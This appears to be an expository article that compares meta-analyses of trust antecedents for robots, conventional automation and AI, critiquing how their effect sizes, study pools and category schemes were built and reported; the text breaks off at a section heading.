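# Trust antecedents in robots, conventional automation and AI systems compared

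## Trust antecedents and how studies of them are pooled

A trust antecedent is a factor that precedes and predicts a person's trust in a machine, such as how often the machine fails or how long the person has worked with it. Researchers have studied trust between people and machines since the 1980s. Since 2011 they have also pooled the results by meta-analysis, which statistically combines many studies of one question. They have done this separately for robots, automation and artificial intelligence (AI).

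An army helicopter pilot may rely on all three kinds of system in one day, turning back when a cockpit alarm sounds, waiting behind a wall while a robot deals with a bomb near the landing strip, and asking a chatbot in the evening to explain a letter from the tax office. If the alarm has gone off for no reason four times this month, the pilot will probably trust it less. It is unclear whether four failures by the robot or four wrong answers from the chatbot would reduce trust as much, or whether a friendly manner, which nobody would look for in an alarm, helps the chatbot. Soldiers do sometimes treat robots as more than equipment. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for the wounded. It is hard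 to imagine a crew doing that for an alarm, but data are needed to show whether trust in robots and trust in alarms are associated with different factors.

### Trust, trustor and trustee

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The person is the trustor and the agent is the trustee, which in studies of technology is a machine. A pilot who could check every alarm without effort or delay would face no uncertainty, and one who lost nothing by acting on a false alarm would not be vulnerable, so neither would need to trust the alarm.

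Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, separate from behaviour. In the framework they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, their term for using the machine, is a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on, and a researcher who looked only at use would record that as distrust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in a much-cited definition from 1995, place trust one step later, as an intention. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, joins the two definitions by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Two studies can therefore both report "trust" but have measured different steps.

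The robot studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled mostly measured trust as an attitude, using a questionnaire that people filled in once, after dealing with the robot. Vulnerability was largely missing, because participants said whether they would trust a robot in some risky situation, or acted in a simulated one, and nobody's life depended on the result. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), the longer Army report of the same work, Hancock, Billings and colleagues call such data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the field.

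An antecedent can also raise trust without making the machine any better, as a more humanlike face may do. An increase in trust therefore does not show that the extra trust is deserved.

### Robots, automation and AI

Lee and See define automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Conventional automation, such as a cockpit alarm, is the narrower class of systems that carry out a fixed, predefined function and do not learn in use.

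Hancock and colleagues describe robots as different from most other automation because they move about, sometimes look like people or animals, and often act at a distance from their operator. The team expected that trust in robots might differ too, but noted that hardly anyone had compared the two directly. They therefore excluded studies of decision aids, which advise a person but have no body to act with. They dropped 78 of the 168 articles they first collected because those articles concerned trust in something other than a robot.

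AI has no defining physical feature. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, counts chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms without a body as AI. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) pools 120 studies and also treats automated driving as a use of AI. It tests whether embodiment makes a difference. Robotic AI has a physical body, virtual AI has an on-screen or spoken identity, and embedded AI is built into other software and has no identity of its own.

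These classes overlap badly. A delivery robot that steers by a learned vision system is a robot, is automation in Lee and See's sense, and is AI. The main automation meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), was meant to extend the earlier robot work to "all of automation interaction". In a report with the same main title, Schaefer, Billings and colleagues call automation "a key dimension of a robot". Despite the rule against non-robots, the 2011 average for robots includes a 1998 questionnaire study by Tenney, Rogers and Pew of what pilots think about cockpit automation, which is very like the helicopter pilot's alarm.

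When each pool includes some machines that belong in the others, a real difference between technologies will tend to look smaller than it is. An observed difference may also come from how the machines were sorted into pools.

### The three-part scheme

Before pooling any studies, Hancock and colleagues listed possible antecedents from the literature and experts in the military, industry and universities. They sorted these into factors of the human, the robot and the environment, and split each group in two.

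| Group | Subgroup | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Ability | prior experience, expertise, workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one) |
| Human | Characteristics | self-confidence, general propensity to trust, attitudes towards robots, personality traits |
| Robot | Performance | reliability, predictability, failure rate, false alarms, level of automation |
| Robot | Attributes | humanlike appearance, robot personality, robot type, adaptability, proximity |
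| Environment | Team collaboration | culture, communication, membership of the same group, shared mental models |
| Environment | Tasking | type of task, complexity, having several tasks at once |

The scheme is easy to apply to other machines. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* uses the same division with more general names: the human trustor, the AI trustee and the context they share.

Some of the sorting is debatable, and it affects the totals. Proximity counts as an attribute of the robot, though it is a relation between the robot and a person. The Army report lists "compliance with the robot" among human abilities, while Lee and See treat compliance as a result of trust. The report also puts demographics under ability in its text but under characteristics in its list of studies.

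The classification of culture has the largest consequences. The scheme treats culture as an environmental factor, but the studies compared people of different nationalities. In one of them, Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did by 1.70 standard deviations, one of the largest experimental effects in the collection. If nationality were treated as a characteristic of the participant, this effect would move to the human group, which had only two experimental studies, and that group would no longer look weak.

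### Effect sizes

A correlation, r, measures how closely a factor and trust move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Questionnaires measure trust with some error, which pulls r towards zero, so some meta-analyses correct for this error and write the corrected value as ρ (rho).

Experiments instead give a difference between groups, d. This is the mean trust in one group minus the mean in the other, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If people rate a reliable robot 5.5 out of 7 and an unreliable one 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1.4, then d is 0.5. A related statistic, g, is d with a slight correction for small samples. Hancock and colleagues follow the convention that an r of 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large. The corresponding values of d are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.

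Meta-analysts write k for the number of studies pooled in an average. It is usually lower than the number of effect sizes, because one study can report several. The 69 correlations in the 2011 robot analysis came from ten studies, with 26 from one doctoral dissertation.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true average. If it excludes zero, the average is probably not due to sampling chance alone. The interval can be narrow even when the studies behind it disagree widely, so meta-analysts also report residual variance, the spread between studies that remains after subtracting what sampling chance would produce. For robot factors, Hancock and colleagues report an average correlation (r) of 0.24, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.31 and a residual variance of 0.20. The square root of 0.20 is about 0.45, so a typical study's correlation could easily lie between −0.2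 and 0.7.

Spread of that kind suggests a moderator, a feature of the study or the system that changes how strongly a factor goes with trust. Yu, for example, tests AI embodiment, the way researchers measured trust, and the design of the study. (Hancock and colleagues use "moderator" more loosely, for the human, robot and environment groups themselves.)

To put a correlation and an experimental difference on one scale, researchers commonly use this formula:

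d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.24, the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) gives 0.48/0.97, or about 0.49. Under this conversion the two values represent the same size of effect, although 0.49 could look twice as large to a reader comparing columns. The value of d rises faster as r grows, so the cockpit study's correlation of 0.86 becomes a d of 3.37.

### What a correlation and an experiment each measure

The formula contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, points out that d in a controlled experiment is the effect of a gap that the experimenter created, so its size depends on how wide the experimenter made the gap. Suppose trust rises in a straight line with some factor, and an experiment sets two groups w standard deviations apart on that factor. The expected difference in trust is then

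d = w × r / √(1 − r²)

and the usual formula is simply the case where w is 2. With r at 0.24, a gap of one standard deviation gives a d of about 0.25 and a gap of three gives about 0.74. The underlying relation is the same each time.

An example Pustejovsky takes from exercise psychology shows how much this can matter. Among 165 high-school students, the intention to exercise correlated at 0.58 with how much they felt others supported their autonomy. The usual formula converts that to a d of 1.42, but an experiment that gave one exercise class a more autonomy-supporting teacher found a d of only 0.70. By the tenth week, the two classes differed by only 1.22 standard deviations in the support they felt. With that value for w, the correlation predicts a d of about 0.87, so the size of the difference in support that the experiment produced explains most of the apparent conflict.

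A correlation between experience with robots and trust in them also doesn't establish that experience causes trust. People who enjoy gadgets may both spend more time with robots and trust them more, without the experience producing the trust. Randomly assigning people to a reliable or an unreliable robot avoids this problem, but the experiment then measures the effect of failure rates chosen by the researcher, which may be far from those people encounter at work.

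A ranking of antecedents that puts reliability above personality partly reflects a difference in how the two are studied. A researcher can make a robot fail on every third trial but cannot assign someone to be an extrovert. Machine factors are therefore often set to widely separated, artificial levels in experiments, while most human factors vary only as much as they naturally do among the people who signed up.

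A factor can also rank low because few studies have examined it. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues could pool eight experimental studies of robot factors but only two of human factors, one of which tested whether men and women gave different trust ratings. A near-zero average from two such studies is weak evidence about expertise, self-confidence or past experience, and Hancock and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that human characteristics are unimportant. They could not rank several antecedents that their experts had named, because there were no usable studies of them.

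Even where studies exist, averaging can hide their findings. One experiment in the 2011 collection, by Wang and colleagues, yielded four correlations between people's attitudes towards robots and their trust: −0.52, −0.17, 0.15 and 0.36. Their plain average is about −0.05, which would look like no relation in a ranking.

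## Robots: the 2011 meta-analysis

The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues was one of the first attempts to estimate how strongly different antecedents are related to trust in robots. Earlier reviews had described the research without pooling the results, and later meta-analyses build on this one. Hancock and colleagues did the work under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory. They begin with the case of SWORD, a combat robot that American forces took to Iraq in 2007 but never used in the field. The robot was fully operational, but technical faults had made it move unexpectedly, and the soldiers did not trust it to behave safely.

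### Search and selection

The team searched databases in psychology, computing and engineering, along with dissertations, Army technical reports and Google Scholar. They also checked reference lists and asked experts to point out missing papers. They then searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with 21 further terms, such as personality, false alarm, workload and culture, until they found no new papers.

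A study had to meet four conditions:

- It measured trust as the outcome of an experimental manipulation. Studies that manipulated trust itself did not qualify.
- The trust was in a robot. This condition ruled out decision aids.
- The participants watched or dealt with a robot, whether physically, virtually or through augmented reality.
- The paper contained enough statistics to calculate an effect size.

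In the longer Army report, Hancock and colleagues account for all 168 articles they collected. They rejected 78 about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that contained no data, 23 that did not measure trust as an outcome and 6 with too few statistics, which left 19. One of the 6 was a rare study of robots in a real emergency, the rescue robots at the World Trade Center.

The journal article instead reports that the search produced 29 empirical papers from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects. But the Army report also counts 29 empirical papers as rejected (23 plus 6), and the reference lists mark only 18 papers as included, the oldest from 1998. Four of the 18 supplied both correlations and experimental effects, and two described the same experiment. The discrepancy does not change any average, but "29 studies" is a poor description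 of the evidence behind the results.

### The two sets of results

Hancock and colleagues averaged the correlations and the experimental effects separately, giving more weight to more precise studies. The correlations came out as follows.

| Factors | Studies | Mean r | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 1,228 |
| Robot | 8 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.31 | 882 |
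| Human | 7 | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.19 | 727 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 645 |
| Robot: performance | 5 | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 607 |
| Robot: attributes | 5 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 | 686 |

The experiments gave larger numbers, as one would expect from the different scale.

| Factors | Studies | Mean d | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 1,567 |
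| Robot | 8 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 1,119 |
| Human | 2 | −0.02 | none given | 202 |
| Environment | 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 | 609 |
| Robot: performance | 2 | 0.71 | none given | 554 |
| Robot: attributes | 8 | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 1,119 |

Hancock and colleagues conclude from these figures that trust depends mostly on the robot, and above all on its performance. They say there is little evidence that human factors affect trust, and they call the environment's role moderate. But they describe the environment's correlation of 0.11 as small, so "moderate" fits only the experimental results.

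The correlational and experimental results appear to agree on performance. The usual conversion turns the correlation of 0.34 into a d of 0.72, almost exactly what the experiments found. The results differ for attributes, where the correlation of 0.03 converts to a d of about 0.06 but the experiments give 0.47. The abstract names performance and attributes as the largest contributors to trust, but only the experiments support this for attributes.

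The text also does not match the table of correlations. In the text, the team state that the intervals for human and environmental factors both include zero, and infer that neither group is strongly associated with trust. But in the table, the interval for environmental factors starts at 0.02, which excludes zero. The interval for human factors starts at 0.00, and rounding could put the true limit on either side of zero. By the test the team apply elsewhere, environmental factors have a weak but real association with trust. The correction is small, but anyone who reads only the text will misunderstand the result.

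### The evidence on performance

Two studies supply all the experimental evidence on performance. *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a dissertation by Ross (2008), examined how people respond to errors by fellow human observers or robotic teammates. It contributed nine comparisons of high and low reliability, with effects from −0.08 to 1.12 and an average of 0.71. The other study, by Tsui, Desai and Yanco, contributed six comparisons of robot behavior, with an average effect of 0.74. Its main finding was that people trusted slow robots more than fast ones.

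Grouping speed with reliability is odd, since a slower robot isn't obviously a better one. Without the study of speed, the only experimental evidence in the meta-analysis that reliability raises trust in robots would be one dissertation. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that two studies may not give a stable average, but add that each found a sizeable effect.

The problem is more serious for the correlations, which come from five studies. Two of the five did not involve a robot, and those two had by far the strongest relations.

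The highest correlation, 0.86, comes from the 1998 survey of pilots. *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995) appears to describe the same survey. The researchers sent questions about cockpit automation to 132 airline pilots who flew the Airbus A-320, the Boeing 747-400 or the Douglas MD-11. The pilots liked their automation and wanted more of it, provided it was simple, reliable and predictable. The survey is useful evidence about aircraft, but it fails three of the four conditions for inclusion because it involved no experimental manipulation and no robots.

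The next highest correlations come from a 2004 paper by Biros, Daly and Gunsch. Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised, seems to report the same experiment. Forty Air Force students and officer cadets used a desktop simulation of an airborne command post to direct aircraft against an enemy. They could steer the aircraft by hand or accept the system's recommendations. Daly told half of them that an enemy had attacked the system and that its advice was now in doubt. A system that recommends moves to a person is a decision aid, which Hancock and colleagues meant to exclude. The Army report lists the 2004 paper both among the excluded papers, under trust in automation, and in the table of included ones.

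Daly's trust questionnaire also shows how such high correlations can arise. Seven of its eleven items asked about trust, three about whether the system seemed predictable and one about whether it seemed dependable. Someone who liked the system could mark all eleven high. The resulting correlation is between two impressions held by the same person, and doesn't involve the system's actual failure rate. The five correlations from the 2004 paper range from 0.48 to 0.69. The Army report labels one of them "level of automation", which Daly did not vary. Daly correlated trust with how often people accepted the recommendations, and if that is the source of the figure, it measures a result of trust rather than an antecedent.

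The three studies with robots look quite different. Ross supplied eleven performance correlations with an average of about 0.03. A study of a robotic health assistant found 0.20, and one by Kidd and Breazeal found −0.44. If each study counts equally, all five average 0.25, and the three with robots average −0.07. Hancock and colleagues weighted by precision, so removing the two studies without robots would not change their 0.34 by exactly this much. Still, the correlations do not show that people trust a robot more when it performs better, though the experiments and common sense suggest that they do.

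The two methods also give very different results within one piece of research by Ross. The nine experimental comparisons of reliability average 0.71, while the nine correlations labelled reliability average about −0.02. Hancock and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

The meta-analysis also misclassified robot papers as automation studies. Its list of papers excluded for studying automation includes "Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration" and a paper on the performance of human-robot teams. If the meta-analysis had included these and left out the two non-robot papers, the 2011 figures would at least have described robots.

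### The evidence on attributes

The low rank of attributes in the correlational analysis depends heavily on the weighting. Four of the five studies have positive averages, from 0.12 to 0.73. The fifth, Ross, contributed 15 correlations, mostly about humanlike appearance, that average roughly zero. Counting the studies equally gives 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 for performance. Weighting by precision is standard, but a ranking that reverses when the weights change is a poor basis for a design rule.

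There are more experiments on attributes, and they contain one fairly consistent result. In all three studies that compared a physically present robot with one that was remote or on a screen, or with a software agent, people trusted the robot in the room more, by 0.37 to 1.45 standard deviations. De Ruyter and colleagues found that people trusted a socially unintelligent robot more than a socially skilled one, by 0.43 standard deviations.

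Much of the remainder is labelled "robot type", and some of it compares robots with people. In a study by Evers and colleagues, both American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more than a human, and most of the effects are above 1. In the study by Tsui and colleagues, people tended to trust a human operator more than a robot with no apparent operator, and three of the effects lie between −0.72 and −0.94. Neither result is about an attribute that a designer could give a robot, and the positive and negative effects partly cancel out when averaged.

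### Human factors, culture and the minus sign

The experimental figure for human factors, −0.02, combines a study of gender with a study of age. Kidd found practically no difference between men and women (0.01) in a master's thesis. Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara found that older adults trusted robots much less than young adults did, with an average effect of −0.88, which is large by the team's convention. This large effect is part of the evidence from which the team concluded that human factors hardly matter.

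The average of −0.02 is also hard to reproduce from these two numbers, whose midpoint is −0.44. The gender study would need about 97% of the weight. Weights based on precision roughly follow sample size, so the age study would have had about seven of the 202 participants. Hancock and colleagues do not show the calculation.

The minus sign is a separate problem. A positive effect of reliability clearly means that better performance brought more trust, but the sign of an age effect depends on which group the researcher subtracts from which. Subtracting old from young would have given +0.88, and the midpoint of the two human studies would then be 0.45, very close to the published 0.47 for the environment.

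In the environmental studies of culture, the meta-analysis counted differences between nationalities as positive, whichever nationality trusted the robot more. Two studies in which Americans reported more trust than Chinese participants count as +0.29 and +0.19, and one in which Chinese participants reported more than Germans counts as +1.70. The average therefore measures the size of the differences between nationalities, regardless of direction. Age differences entered with a minus sign, which helps to explain why the environment ranks above the human in the experiments. The comparison of Chinese and German participants also raises the plain average of the environmental studies from 0.25 to 0.54.

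The correlational analysis of human factors includes seven studies. The average correlation with trust is 0.09, but hardly any of the individual results are close to that. Several are large. Li, Rau and Li found a correlation of 0.77 between personality traits and trust, and Evers and colleagues found 0.61 for comfort with the robot. Other studies found negative correlations.

### Why the overall average exceeds its parts

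In both tables, the average for all factors is higher than the average for robot, human or environmental factors alone. This is possible only because many studies belong to more than one group.

An overall average can be higher than every group's average when some studies belong to more than one group. Suppose study A tests a robot factor and finds an effect of 0.9, study B tests a human factor and also finds 0.9, and study C tests one factor of each kind and finds 0 for both. The robot average (A and C) and the human average (B and C) are both 0.45, but the overall average is 0.6 because it counts C only once. The 2011 data overlap in this way. For example, Kidd's thesis contributes to all three groups in the experimental table.

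A gap as small as the one between 0.26 and 0.24 in the correlations could easily arise like this. The experimental figure is harder to explain, because the effects listed in the Army report average 0.47 when each study counts equally, well below the published 0.71. Dropping the minus signs from the two studies with negative averages gives 0.71. The same step moves the robot average from 0.56 to 0.67, which also matches the published figure. These matches may be a coincidence of the weighting, since the published average for attributes does not fit the pattern. Even if 0.71 is correct, it combines the effects of reliability, nationality, age and physical presence, so a designer can't use it to estimate the effect of any one of them.

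### Gaps in the research

Besides cautioning about the small human effect, Hancock and colleagues note that researchers had barely studied several factors, including training, self-confidence, workload and the general propensity to trust, and that there was little evidence on false alarms by robots. None of the 116 effects in the Army report is labeled "false alarms" or "failure rate", though the team give both as examples of performance factors. The 2011 data therefore can't be used to estimate how four false alarms, like those the pilot experienced, would affect trust in a robot.

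The team also could not say whether trust in robots differs from trust in other automation, because there were "few if any" direct comparisons. They leave open the possibility that the two are basically alike, in which case the larger literature on automation would apply to robots until new evidence showed otherwise. The closest thing to a direct comparison in their pool is an experiment by Powers, Kiesler and colleagues that tested a humanoid robot against a computer agent, and the team coded it as a test of proximity.

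Later work pooled more studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* widened the search to the alarms, decision aids and other automation that the 2011 rules were meant to exclude. Then, in 2021, *Evolving Trust in Robots* returned to robots with newer evidence.

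## Conventional automation: the 2016 meta-analysis

In 2016 Kristin Schaefer, Jessie Chen, James Szalma and Peter Hancock published *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, a counterpart to the robot study that covers automation in general. It pools 164 experimental comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. In the automation experiments, human factors affected trust almost as much as the machine did, whereas in the 2011 robot experiments they had, on average, made no difference.

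### Whether the robot studies are in the pool

Two years earlier, the same four researchers and three other colleagues had written a US Army Research Laboratory report on the subject (ARL-TR-6984). Its stated purpose was to review the evidence on trust in automation and compare it with the 2011 findings on robots. The team reasoned that robots are partly automated, so whatever affects trust in automation may help to explain trust in robots. This comparison only works if the two sets of studies are kept separate. But the 2016 article, by its own description, expands the robot work to cover all automation, so it seems to pool the robot studies with the others.

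The 2016 analysis probably did not simply add new studies to those from 2011. The 2011 analysis had 69 correlations and the 2016 analysis has 63, so the team must have dropped at least six of the old ones or changed how it counted. In 2011 the team also averaged five experimental studies of environmental factors, but in 2016 it had too few to average. If it had kept all the robot studies, those five would have been available, unless it raised the minimum number required or moved some factors to another group. The team therefore probably excluded most of the robot studies, though it may have kept a few.

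If all eleven robot experiments, which average 0.71, were among the 30 studies behind the 2016 average of 0.48, and each study counted equally, the other nineteen would average only about 0.35. The gap between robots and automation factors would then appear much larger than the published averages suggest.

### The results

The last column below converts each correlation to the scale of the experiments with the usual formula.

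| Factors | Experiments: mean g | Correlations: mean r | r converted to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Automation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Environment | too few studies | too few studies | |

In the experiments, human and automation factors have nearly the same average effect on trust. They differ by 0.04 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.4. This difference is well within the likely error. The 2011 average, based on eleven experiments, had a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. Thirty similar studies would reduce that to roughly 0.11, and each group here contains at most thirty.

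Human factors appear to matter about as much as automation factors in the experiments, but hardly at all in the correlational results. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in trust associated with a factor, which is about 17% for automation factors and under 3% for human factors.

Part of the conflict could come from how far apart the experimenters set their groups. Solving Pustejovsky's version of the conversion formula for the gap that would reconcile each pair of figures gives about 1.2 standard deviations for automation factors and about 3 for human factors. One would expect the larger gap for automation factors, because experimenters can vary machines much more freely than people. A gap of 3 is possible where researchers recruit from two extremes, such as students and pensioners, but it is implausible as an average across human factors.

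More likely, the experiments and the correlations covered different factors. An experiment on human characteristics may compare age groups, while a correlational study may relate trust to scores on a personality questionnaire. For machine characteristics, some correlations may link trust to how reliable people *think* the system is, as Daly's command-post study did. That study would fit this pool far better than it fitted the pool of robot studies.

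The overall averages also need careful interpretation. The overall g of 0.48 is lower than the figures for both the human and automation groups. The few environmental studies may have pulled it down, or the human and automation groups may share studies, as the groups did in 2011. The overall correlation of 0.34 is much closer to the automation figure than to the human one. If those two groups made up the whole pool and did not overlap, automation factors would have carried nearly three-quarters of the weight.

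### What the factors look like in an experiment

Research on trust in automation covers systems such as alarms, route planners, decision aids and automated vehicles. In most of these studies, the experimenter sets the automation factors. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) summarises an experiment by de Vries and colleagues, who found that people trusted automated help with route planning less when it made many errors.

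Even the error rate doesn't have one fixed effect on trust. Lyons and colleagues found that unexpected behaviour by a robot reduced trust less when the robot explained its decisions. The effect may also change over time. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites work by Desai and colleagues in which operators could switch a robot between full autonomy and assisted navigation, and the effect of poor reliability on trust became less apparent over time. But it also cites evidence that robot errors do lasting damage to trust. These studies tested robots, but there is no obvious reason why their findings wouldn't apply to a route planner. An average of 0.53 combines short and long experiments, and systems that explain their decisions with systems that don't.

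Human factors include passing states as well as lasting traits. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* lists mood, fatigue and vigilance alongside age, personality and expertise. Experimenters can induce some of the passing states, for instance by keeping people awake all night. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) collects some findings on lasting differences but warns that the research is very limited. Mexicans trusted automated decision aids more than Americans did. Extroverts were more likely to trust automation, and neurotic people less likely. Older adults were more likely to trust it than younger adults, and their trust in decision aids more closely matched the aids' quality.

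One experiment on that list combined a human factor with an automation factor. The decision aid's interface showed a picture of a human expert, and the picture swayed older adults less than younger ones. A made-up set of results shows what happens to such an experiment in a meta-analysis. Say that people rate their trust from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Plain aid | Aid with picture |
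|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The picture raised trust by an average of 0.5 across the two age groups, which goes into the pool as an automation factor. Older adults trusted the aid more than younger adults did, by an average of 0.3 across its two versions, and this goes in as a human factor. Both figures are correct, but they omit the most useful result: the picture raised trust four times as much among younger adults as among older ones, which eliminated the age difference. A designer who read only the pooled figures would add the picture for everyone, including older adults, whose trust it raised very little.

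### Where the sorting breaks down

The three-part scheme counts prior experience as a human factor, which is awkward for an alarm that someone has used for years. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) instead divides trust into dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation; situational trust, which depends on the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from experience with the particular system.

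Some of the human effect of 0.49 may reflect the machine's performance, measured through the user's memory of it. For example, if a helicopter pilot's alarm has gone off for no reason four times in a month, a researcher who asks about the pilot's past experience with the alarm would record a human factor. A researcher who sets the false-alarm rate in a simulator would record an automation factor, even though the pilot learns the same thing about the alarm in both cases.

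The number of environmental studies has a similar problem, because it depends partly on who classifies the factors. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* lists culture among the human factors and lists cultural factors again under the environment. It also treats proximity as part of the environment, whereas the 2011 scheme treated it as an attribute of the robot.

Some of the shortage is probably real, though. The environmental factors include weather, the physical layout and the other systems the machine works with. These matter a great deal to a pilot, but in a desktop experiment they are usually the same for every participant, so nobody can measure their effect.

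### How much of the research the averages cover

Hoff and Bashir reviewed the same field without pooling the results. They searched for experiments from January 2002 to June 2013 in which people used an automated system to reach a goal, and found 127 eligible studies in 101 papers. The 2016 meta-analysis includes at most 46 studies, little more than a third as many, and fewer if some supplied both experimental effects and correlations.

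The two collections have different inclusion rules, so missing studies don't account for all of the difference between them. Hoff and Bashir accepted experiments that measured a trust-related behaviour, such as following the system's advice, instead of trust itself. A meta-analysis also needs statistics to calculate an effect size, and a review does not. Still, the averages could easily shift if they included more of the field's studies. The definition of trust is loose here too. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* quotes one that describes a user who is "confident in and willing to rely on" the system, which combines the attitude and the intention that Lee and See kept separate.

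### A real difference or more studies

Later papers mostly cite the 2016 result uncritically. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* cites it as further confirmation that both automation and human performance matter. "Confirmation" is too strong for human performance, because the 2011 experiments had not found that it mattered.

People's characteristics plausibly do matter more with automation than with robots. A decision aid only offers advice, so the user has to decide each time whether to take it. An expert with a light workload can check the advice, but a tired novice may have to accept it or guess. The user's skill may matter less with a robot that carries out the task in full view.

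The age findings fit this idea to some extent. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to trust automation, but in the 2011 robot data they trusted robots much less. This contrast is tentative because the findings come from different studies with different tasks, and no participant compared a robot with a decision aid.

The "more studies" explanation has stronger support. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues had only two experiments on human factors and called for more. If the minus sign on the age effect is reversed, the unweighted average of those two experiments is very close to the 0.49 for automation. Most of the apparent change in the experiments could therefore come from that sign and the weight given to the other study.

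The correlations are a better test because the robot evidence for them was less thin, with seven studies behind the 2011 average for human factors. That average was 0.09, and the 2016 figure for automation, 0.16, falls inside the interval around it. In these data, human factors look about as weakly related to trust in automation as to trust in robots.

Later robot research also favours this explanation. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of patients who exercised with a robot or a computer, summarises the earlier findings. Human factors were not found to be significant for robots in 2011, but were found to affect trust in automation in 2016. When Hancock and colleagues later had more robot studies to pool, they found that some of these factors were significant for robots too.

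## Robots again: the 2021 meta-analysis and later ones

In *Evolving Trust in Robots*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, Peter Hancock updated his 2011 meta-analysis, the first on robots, with Theresa Kessler, Alexandra Kaplan, Christopher Brill and James Szalma. They added every newer article that qualified. They concluded that the three categories of antecedent were still valid and that several more individual factors significantly affect trust. They also replaced the "environment" category with "context".

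The abstract gives no effect sizes or study counts. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, credits the paper with a correlation of 0.60 for robot performance and 0.45 for robot attributes. But Kalluri describes the pool inconsistently, as 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another. The second pair is the sum of the counts for six groups of factors. Adding up groups can count the same people twice, so the summed participant total should be larger, yet it is smaller. Kalluri also lists transparency, warmth and communication at 0.45 each, which is the figure for attributes as a whole. The 0.60 needs to be checked against the original paper before it is used in a ranking.

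### What "sequential" means here

The 2021 team called their meta-analysis "sequential and comparative". It is sequential because it builds on an earlier analysis as new studies appear, and comparative because it lists where the new results agree with the old ones and where they differ.

Medical researchers use "sequential" in a stricter sense, for trials that correct for repeated checks of the results. Researchers may check several times as patients' data come in, and each check is another chance of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing, two checks at the usual 5% level will produce a false positive about 8% of the time, and five checks about 14%. Sequential trials therefore require stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Some medical researchers apply the same correction when they update a meta-analysis.

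The abstract of *Evolving Trust in Robots* does not mention a correction for multiple tests, which matters because the paper's main new result is that more factors are significant. If a team tests twenty factors that have nothing to do with trust, on average one will pass a 5% test by chance. The newly significant factors are unlikely to all be flukes, but their effect sizes would be much more useful than a list of them.

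### From the triad to the flower

In *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) called the 2011 scheme the "triad" and its successor the "flower". The flower keeps the human and robot categories and adds context, meaning the circumstances of a particular encounter between a person and a robot. The team also identified significant individual factors within each category.

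"Context" is a better name for the category than "environment", because in 2011 it already included culture, communication and the type of task, which few people would call an environment. Readers can compare the old and new averages for the category only if no factors changed category when the label changed.

The abstract also states that the new analysis "validates" the three categories. Finding significant factors in every category is weak support for them, because almost any other way of sorting the same factors would probably give the same result. For example, one could sort them by whether a designer can change them and find significant factors in both groups.

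A better test is whether factors in the same category behave more like each other than like factors in other categories. The 2011 correlations do badly on this test. Within the robot category, the average correlation was 0.34 for performance and 0.03 for attributes. The human and environment categories were nearly identical, at 0.09 and 0.11. The AI model uses the same categories, but this adds no independent support because, according to Hancock, it took them from the earlier work.

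### What a changed result can mean

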